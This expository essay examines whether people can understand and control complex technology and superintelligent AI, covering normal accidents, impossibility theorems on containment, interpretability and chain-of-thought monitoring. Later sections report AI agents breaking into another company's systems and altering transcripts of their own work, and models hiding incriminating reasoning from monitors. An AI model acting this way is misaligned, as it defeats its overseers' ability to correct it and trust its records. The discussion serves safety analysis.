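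The political scientist Charles Lindblom had offered a better reply, which was that nobody needs to understand the whole of society if people change it in small steps and someone looks after each important interest. Winner answered that nothing guarantees a good overall result, especially when change is fast. Lindblom also held that societies can survive some changes only if they happen slowly, so his reply would offer little reassurance about an intelligence explosion.

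Winner's best example of lost control comes from 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered Germany's army to mobilise, but he hoped to avoid fighting France and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke said it was impossible, because the plan moved two million men on a railway timetable that had taken a year to prepare. Winner notes that, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman, evidence suggests the army could have halted the advance. The Kaiser lost control partly because he didn't know enough to contradict his expert.

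In *The Dawn of the Entanglement* (2010), the computer scientist Daniel Hillis explained how programmers came to know so little about their own programs. In the twentieth century, Hillis wrote, they could tell a computer exactly what to do, but now they mostly link systems that other people built. To get the time of day, for instance, a programmer calls a library routine, which calls the operating system, which uses a complicated protocol to query other computers. Few programmers know the details, and relying on them would be bad practice because they may change. Hillis's 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (Long Now Foundation) described simulated walking machines, bred by trial and error, that exploited a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic the programmers didn't know about.

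Old systems also accumulate features. The Wall Street Journal's *The Rise of the Kluges* (2023), a review of Arbesman's book *Overcomplicated*, describes how engineers add layers, connect systems to one another and handle rare cases until the result is nearly impossible to simplify. The review concludes that as long as experts can't fully understand or control such systems, "the rate of catastrophic failures will only keep increasing". Arbesman is more hopeful and thinks people can learn to live with machines they only partly understand by studying them as biologists study organisms.

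### The argument in steps

These writers disagree about a good deal, but a common argument runs through their work:

1. Useful technology keeps getting more complex.
2. Beyond some level of complexity, people can't understand it.
3. People can't control what they can't understand.
4. So people will lose control of their technology.

The first premise is usually true, though engineers sometimes simplify. Jet engines, for example, have far fewer moving parts than the piston engines they replaced in airliners.

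The second premise depends on how the parts are connected. A machine with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs of parts that might affect each other. If engineers divide it into 100 modules of 100 parts, and each module affects the others only as a unit, about 500,000 pairs remain. Hillis's programmer can ignore how the clock works for the same reason. Modules let people build things that none of them could understand as a whole, but this approach fails when parts in different modules affect each other in ways nobody planned.

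Aspirin shows that the third premise is false as it stands. To control something, people need to see how it behaves, have an action available whose effect they know, and have time to take it. Understanding helps with all three, and matters most when something unprecedented happens. The argument therefore needs evidence that complex systems produce surprises too fast or too strange for people to handle.

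### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to provide that evidence in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He described systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody expected and that operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people can't easily step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its failures rarely become disasters. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power station, will sooner or later have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

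His main example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had left closed after maintenance blocked the water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened but failed to close again. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for over two hours. The operators also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

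Testing could not have covered every such combination. At one test a minute, trying every pair of failures in a machine with 10,000 parts would take 95 years, and this accident involved more than two failures. Extra safeguards may not help, because they can fail too. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

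Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to carry out orders instantly and without debate.

Three Mile Island is a weaker example of an unavoidable accident than Perrow made it seem. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they realised what was wrong in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors understood the danger and warned his colleagues, but the organisations involved failed to pass the warning on to Three Mile Island.

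### The flash crash

Financial markets offer a faster example. On 6 May 2010 an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts.

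The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. Shares took longer to recover. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent, but most prices were nearly back to normal within about half an hour.

The regulators needed almost five months to publish their explanation, and people still dispute it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Wiener predicted this delay in understanding. But the five-second pause worked even though no one understood the crash, because it loosened the coupling.

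Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of them, which made it harder for traders to work out what funds holding the halted shares were worth. Perrow would have expected a new safeguard to add to the confusion in this way.

### Whether careful organisations can escape

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which seemed to do much better than Perrow's theory allowed. The sailors who launch and land jets on a carrier are young and rarely stay long, and they work on a crowded, moving deck among fuel and weapons. The researchers found that these organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma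 about management. A carrier's crew followed strict routines in normal conditions, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decision, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove towards them, flashing his lights to make them stop.

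Sagan was especially doubtful about adding backups. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so the crew could report whether the radar had been destroyed. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and its backup, which is what they expected at the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military organisations often hid their mistakes or treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, so they learned less than the Berkeley research suggested they could.

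It is hard to tell which side is right by counting disasters. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power 77 years ago. If the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 3.8% every year since then, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one. The absence of such a war therefore can't show that the risk is small enough to live with for centuries. Sagan does show that good practices found on an aircraft carrier don't automatically spread to organisations with more secrecy and less practice at dealing with real emergencies.

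### Why flying became safer

Airlines provide much better statistics, because people fly so often. Perrow classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, and they have since become more complex, as computers with millions of lines of code have replaced many mechanical controls and gauges. The number of passengers also rose, from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, found that flying had become safer. This suggests that complexity alone does not determine how often disasters happen.

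| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold over half a century, halving roughly every nine years. Results vary a lot from year to year, but one or two bad years do not cancel the long-term fall. The International Air Transport Association counted one fatal accident and 72 deaths on board in 2023, then seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on 40.6 million flights in 2024. In June 2025, a single Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board.

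This is compatible with Perrow's claim that some accidents were unavoidable, since he didn't say they would become more frequent. But it refutes the prediction that catastrophic failures must keep increasing while experts can't fully understand their systems. Some of the added complexity made flying safer, such as equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit a mountain or another plane. Organisations also matter a great deal. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was about 36 times that in the safest, although airlines everywhere fly much the same kinds of aircraft.

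Airlines became safer largely because people could learn from accidents and apply the lessons widely. When two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea. They also put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin split. The tests revealed metal fatigue, which designers everywhere could then guard against. Because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical planes, engineers who find a fault in one can repair them all. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so a lesson remains useful for decades.

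People in aviation learn from near misses too, though they had to be taught to share them. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system that let any pilot report near misses.

### What one irreversible failure would take away

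All this learning depended on failures that the industry could survive. A plane crash is irreversible for its victims, but others can investigate it, ground similar planes and try again. If a superintelligence permanently escaped human control, nobody could use the lesson to correct it. Standardization lets developers repair every copy of an AI model at once, but it also gives every copy the same faults, so using one copy to check another may fail in the way that Thule's backup could have.

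Developers can still learn from the failures of weaker systems, as OpenAI did when it stopped training its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet. These lessons will help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways and developers have time to apply what they learn. In an intelligence explosion, a new generation of models might arrive before anyone had finished investigating the previous one.

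Even the aviation industry doesn't always learn from one accident in time to prevent the next. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down to prevent a stall. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots about it. In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected the software, and Boeing started work on a fix. It had not finished when another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, killing 157 people.

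## What mathematical theorems say about predicting and controlling machines

If nobody could learn from a superintelligence's first escape, its builders would want to be certain beforehand that it wouldn't escape. Engineers have proved mathematically that particular programs will never make particular mistakes, but some computer scientists argue that other theorems make such certainty impossible for a superintelligence.

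### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halts when it finds some. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody could be sure the program would run forever until Andrew Wiles proved him right in the 1990s.

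In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. If someone had such a checker, they could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

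In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no checker can tell correctly for every program whether it has the property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, can still be easy to answer.

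### The proof about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harmful machines. It defines a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. R must be able to run any program that a computer could run. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

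Their proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms humans only if T halts.
3. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T halts. This would solve the halting problem, so the perfect harm checker can't exist.

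Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, turned this into a claim about what people could do. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explains in the release that if the checker kept running, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI, so the checker would be unusable.

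### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

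However, a single program can have the same problem if it will run any other program it receives. Nobody can say in general what such a program will do, since that depends on what it is given to run. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that designers could build a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs, and that ordinary problems don't require it to. Alfonseca and colleagues think that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under the restrictions that existing verification methods require. Today's AI agents write and run their own programs, so a strict ban on this would make them less useful.

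A simple solution to Rahwan's difficulty is to set a time limit. If the checker hasn't proved within an hour that a program is safe, the operators don't run it. The Linux operating system does much the same with small programs that users want to run inside its core, rejecting any that its checker can't verify. A cautious checker also rejects some harmless programs. Using a time limit doesn't contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controls let it act whenever it is harmless. A superintelligence allowed to do only what people could verify might be safe without being "containable" in their sense.

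They also mention approximate methods, whose error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. They add that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but computability theory can't determine whether it would.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among machines with the same number of internal states. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. People now know which of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines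 halt when started on a blank tape, although no method can determine this for machines of every size.

Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, but containment may also depend on how the program works. For example, a machine might write a dangerous secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of leak. But the three-step proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it works equally well if the harmful act is writing the secret in memory. Fox expects containment to be undecidable anyway.

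### What engineers proved about seL4

The best-known proof about a particular program concerns seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among other programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that, for every possible input, seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a separate mathematical specification allows. The proof implies, for instance, that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, so it settles the halting problem for this one program.

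Researchers later proved that seL4 enforces its access rules. If the system's designers set the permissions correctly, no program running on the kernel can alter memory without permission, even if nobody has examined the program. Containing a program therefore doesn't always require predicting what it will do.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. None of the proofs covers a faulty chip. They also don't cover a person who reads a program's output and is persuaded to help it, which is one way Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner might escape.

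The proof also took about twenty person-years. At that rate, verifying 50 million lines of code would take about 115,000 person-years. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, so labour may soon be a smaller obstacle than specifying what to prove. Klein and colleagues could state exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody has defined "harm to humans" exactly enough to use in a proof. An AI model also consists mostly of numbers set by training, which no programmer chose for reasons that could be used in a proof.

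### Machines that halt and machines that rewrite themselves

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. It also recommends that every system halt within a fixed number of steps. People could then test a system on every input in principle, but not in practice, because a message of only forty characters, at eight bits each, has about 10⁹⁶ possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

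The paper's more practical suggestion is a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard, but all the difficulty then lies in writing the judge. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that the guarantee can fail when programmers run a model in a loop, as they do to make an agent. A judge that checks each step separately may approve steps whose combined effect is unacceptable. The paper concedes that a system can still be misaligned even when its alignment is decidable.

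In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that halting machines don't solve the problem. He accepts that people can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no method can decide, for every statement in a simple logical language, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks it isn't enough for developers to check only the system they are about to run, because a machine that improves itself will soon be a different system.

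He therefore proves a version of Rice's theorem for machines that rewrite themselves. If a rule for self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no method can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety unchanged. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

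The theorem is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A program could answer "1" to everything, with every modification adding one to its answer. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet its answer would provably always be positive. The theorem doesn't apply here, because adding one never turns a program that gives positive answers into one that doesn't. Designers of a more useful machine could try to preserve safety in the same way, by installing a new version only if it came with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita classes this as a sacrifice of generality. The machine would have to forgo improvements that it couldn't prove safe, but no theorem shows that this would prevent it from becoming superintelligent.

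Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of proof containing ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a machine could never fully justify trusting a successor that reasoned by the same rules. Mathematicians face the same limit with the systems they use, and it rarely worries them.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because any adequate supervisor would be just as hard to verify. This is a serious problem if the supervisor must work out by itself what the other machine will do, but less serious if the supervised machine must supply a proof, because a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them.

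Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose keeping a variety of AI agents with different goals, so that none can dominate. To explore this, they ran ten ethical debates among language models, with a total of 1,029 comments. Freely available models changed their opinions more often than commercial ones. The experiment shows how easily some models influence one another, but it doesn't test the mathematical claim. It is also poor evidence that rival superintelligences would prevent one another from dominating.

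Other results concern how much computation a method needs. *Position* (2025), on training AI models with human feedback, argues that no method can be representative of human values, robust and feasible to compute at the same time if the standards for the first two are strict enough. It doesn't specify how strict those standards would be in practice, and it warns that developers might use such results to excuse inadequate work.

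### Requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, gives the minimum number of responses a controller needs. For example, suppose a gust of wind pushes a boat between one and eight metres off course, and the steersman can either do nothing or steer back by four metres.

| Push from the wind (metres) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
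| Position if the steersman does nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Position if he steers back by 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position if he steers back only after a push of 5 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With any one response, different gusts lead to different positions, so a steersman with two responses can reach the same position for at most two of the eight gusts. At least four positions therefore remain possible, whichever responses he chooses. He would need eight responses to finish in the same position every time. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes.

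Ashby's law counts a controller's responses, not its intelligence, and the number required depends on what the controller is trying to do. If the boat only has to stay within a channel four metres wide, two responses are enough. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), the law also depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and real cases have to satisfy that assumption. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes a generalised version that goes much further than Ashby's law, in which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If that version held without exception, people could never control anything more complex than themselves.

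A controller can also reduce the number of disturbances or increase the number of possible responses. A harbour wall that kept every push below three metres would leave only two disturbances. A steersman who could make three corrections in a row, each with two options, would have eight combinations to choose from. One with an autopilot could have thousands, since the law applies to the steersman and his tools together.

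Most importantly, some responses give the same outcome for many disturbances. A working off switch stops the machine whatever it was about to do, so the calculation for the boat does not apply to it. A superintelligence might find ways to defeat the switch, such as copying itself to another computer, and people would then need a response to each one. But whether it could do so depends on the machine and the safeguards, and can't be determined from Ashby's law.

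Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and argues that only what it will do counts towards control. By this standard, Wiener's operators would not have control, because they have a working off switch but don't know when to use it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

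The results of a rule can be hard to predict even when the rule is fully known. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, studied rows of black and white cells that change colour step by step. Under his Rule 30, a cell takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had if the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Much of the resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram thinks there is no real shortcut to the millionth row that avoids working out the rows before it. He calls this computational irreducibility. Other rules do have shortcuts. If a cell turns black whenever exactly one of its neighbours was black, and the first row has a single black cell, a short formula gives the colour of any cell in any later row.

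Wolfram based his general claim about irreducibility mostly on experiments with many such rules, so it doesn't have the same standing as Turing's theorem. The claim also concerns speed, so somebody with a faster computer can run an irreducible program ahead of time and see what happens, provided they can give it the same inputs. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible systems become predictable if one ignores the small details, just as engineers can predict the pressure in a boiler without following each molecule.

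Chess shows that we can sometimes predict what an intelligent player will achieve without predicting its moves. The builders of Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points, and anyone can forecast this without knowing which moves the stronger player will choose.

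Vinge's claim that people can't see past the singularity is therefore too strong. Bostrom replied that if the creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, other people could predict a good deal about the future from what those creators want. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. But people can predict a result from a goal only if they know the goal. Deep Blue's builders knew its goal because they had programmed it, whereas a trained AI model may have learned a goal that nobody intended. The chess example also suggests that if a superintelligence wanted something its makers opposed, they would lose, even though they couldn't say how.

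### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected more of these arguments than anyone else. His papers combine theorems with analogies, so their conclusions are only as strong as their weaker steps.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be equally intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. However, being able to predict decisions may not make someone equally intelligent. A poor chess player can predict every move of a chess program by running an identical copy with the same settings. The definition compares a superintelligence with people working without computers, so the argument doesn't rule out prediction by people who use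 them. It does make it unlikely that an unaided person could predict every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still make useful statistical predictions.

He next claims that advanced AI is unexplainable, meaning that for some decisions no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a system that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide on a mortgage. The applicant would learn little from a list of all the facts and their weights, but an explanation that mentioned only the two most important would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision.

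Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. The theorem is true, but treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision is an analogy. We also can't tell from the theorem which decisions resist compression. Good explanations leave out most of what happened. In another of his examples, a chess program explains why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. That would fully justify the move without describing how the program found it.

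Yampolskiy uses "incomprehensible" to mean that no human could completely understand an accurate explanation of some decisions. He points out that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so some possible minds have too many states for a person to represent. The counting is sound, but people understand many things, such as the weather, without representing every state. He also cites theorems showing that simple kinds of computer can't recognise patterns that more powerful kinds can. These theorems don't show that people are in the weaker class, since Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can carry out any computation, though it would often take far too long.

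Yampolskiy argues the rest of his case for incomprehensibility by analogy. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to us with an adult explaining quantum physics to a small child, and suggests that nobody could understand an idea that required an IQ above 250. But IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult an idea is. The comparison with children is more persuasive, though adults can often break a difficult explanation into steps and check them one at a time.

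*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders.

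To prove that explicit control is impossible, he imagines ordering the machine to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every order, but no person could carry out that one either. A machine could reply that the order is contradictory and wait for another. Control in the ordinary sense means keeping a system within chosen bounds and being able to correct or stop it, which doesn't require the system to carry out contradictory orders.

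Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is more substantial. A machine that does what it thinks people would want if they were wiser is no longer controlled by people as they are now. At the other extreme, a machine that obeys every coherent order will obey a murderer. He concludes that people can trade control for safety but can't have complete control and complete safety. This is an argument about values, not a theorem, and designers could combine the two approaches by building a machine that refuses harmful orders but always lets authorised people switch it off. They would still have to decide who was authorised and make sure the switch worked.

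Yampolskiy also uses a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the "model" in the theorem can be extremely crude. The theorem requires only that the simplest of the best possible controllers respond to the system's state by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below 18 degrees.

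Yampolskiy quotes another writer's argument, which doesn't depend on any theorem about computation. Even if someone built an AI system and proved it safe, somebody else could remove the safeguards from a copy and distribute the altered version. This is a good reason to think that controlling one system would not be enough. It is also a problem of security and law, and people can reduce it without solving it completely.

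Yampolskiy complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and argues that researchers should do so before investing in solutions. Yudkowsky had already replied, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that calling a safe superintelligence impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single working design would refute. There is no general proof of impossibility and no working design, so neither side has established its case.

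Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but he doesn't think partial safety is enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Whether it is enough depends on how much risk remains. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year would add up to only about 0.1% over a thousand years, while a 1% chance each year would probably lead to a catastrophe within a century. The theorems rule out a single perfect test for all programs, but they don't establish how much risk a particular machine would pose.

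## Whether people can still understand and check advanced AI

Theorems can't settle how dangerous a particular machine is, so its developers have to examine the machine. They can look inside it, read the reasoning it writes as it works, or check its results. This is harder than examining ordinary software, because nobody wrote the part of an AI model that determines its output.

### Why a model is opaque to its makers

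A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers write a fairly short program that gives the network some text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. After training on trillions of words, the network can write working software, but its developers don't know what most of the weights are for.

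Researchers first tried to explain networks by studying their neurons, the small units that pass numbers to one another. They found that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

This happens because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose each concept is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. With 10,000 neurons, only 10,000 directions can be at right angles to one another. But two random directions typically overlap by only about 1%, so the network can use far more than 10,000 directions with little confusion, as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

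### Looking inside

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, correspond to something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, so the feature influenced what the model wrote.

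Researchers can also trace how features affect one another through pathways called circuits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

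The researchers could explain only a small part of what the model did. They traced circuits in a simplified copy of the model, which chose the same next word as the original about half the time. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only some of the calculation. A prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, while an agent's reasoning about one task can run to tens of thousands of words.

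People in the field disagree about how far this work can go. In April 2025 Amodei hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in AI models. A month later Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that nobody could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person could grasp. By December Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain whole models to solving particular problems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

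Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about complete explanations, but overseers could manage with much less. Doctors used aspirin for decades without fully understanding how it worked, and a reliable sign that a model was lying would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the model. Nobody has such a sign yet for the long tasks that agents now carry out.

Another option is to build models that are easier to understand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, which made the circuits for simple tasks small enough to follow completely. But they estimated that these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. A company that built only such models would therefore quickly fall behind its rivals.

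Investigators can't always examine a model's internal workings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. According to Henry, METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability, and OpenAI told the investigators that the main model was no longer available to question. METR found that the agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out more skilful forgeries that it had missed.

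OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these agents. The company says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Reading what a model writes

AI companies train models to reason in writing before they answer, and call this writing a chain of thought. Most models can do only a fixed number of calculation steps for each word they produce. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Overseers can read these notes too, usually with the help of another AI model.

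A model's written reasoning is useful only if it is accurate and reasonably complete. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its circuits had combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that written reasoning might also become less accurate if developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked good, and harder to read as training relied more on trial and error and less on human text.

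Early measurements were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that most leading models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning generally helped. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were still too poor at controlling their written reasoning for this to be a major risk. But by autumn the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own safety documentation describes as harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating, though the company found no sign of hidden codes.

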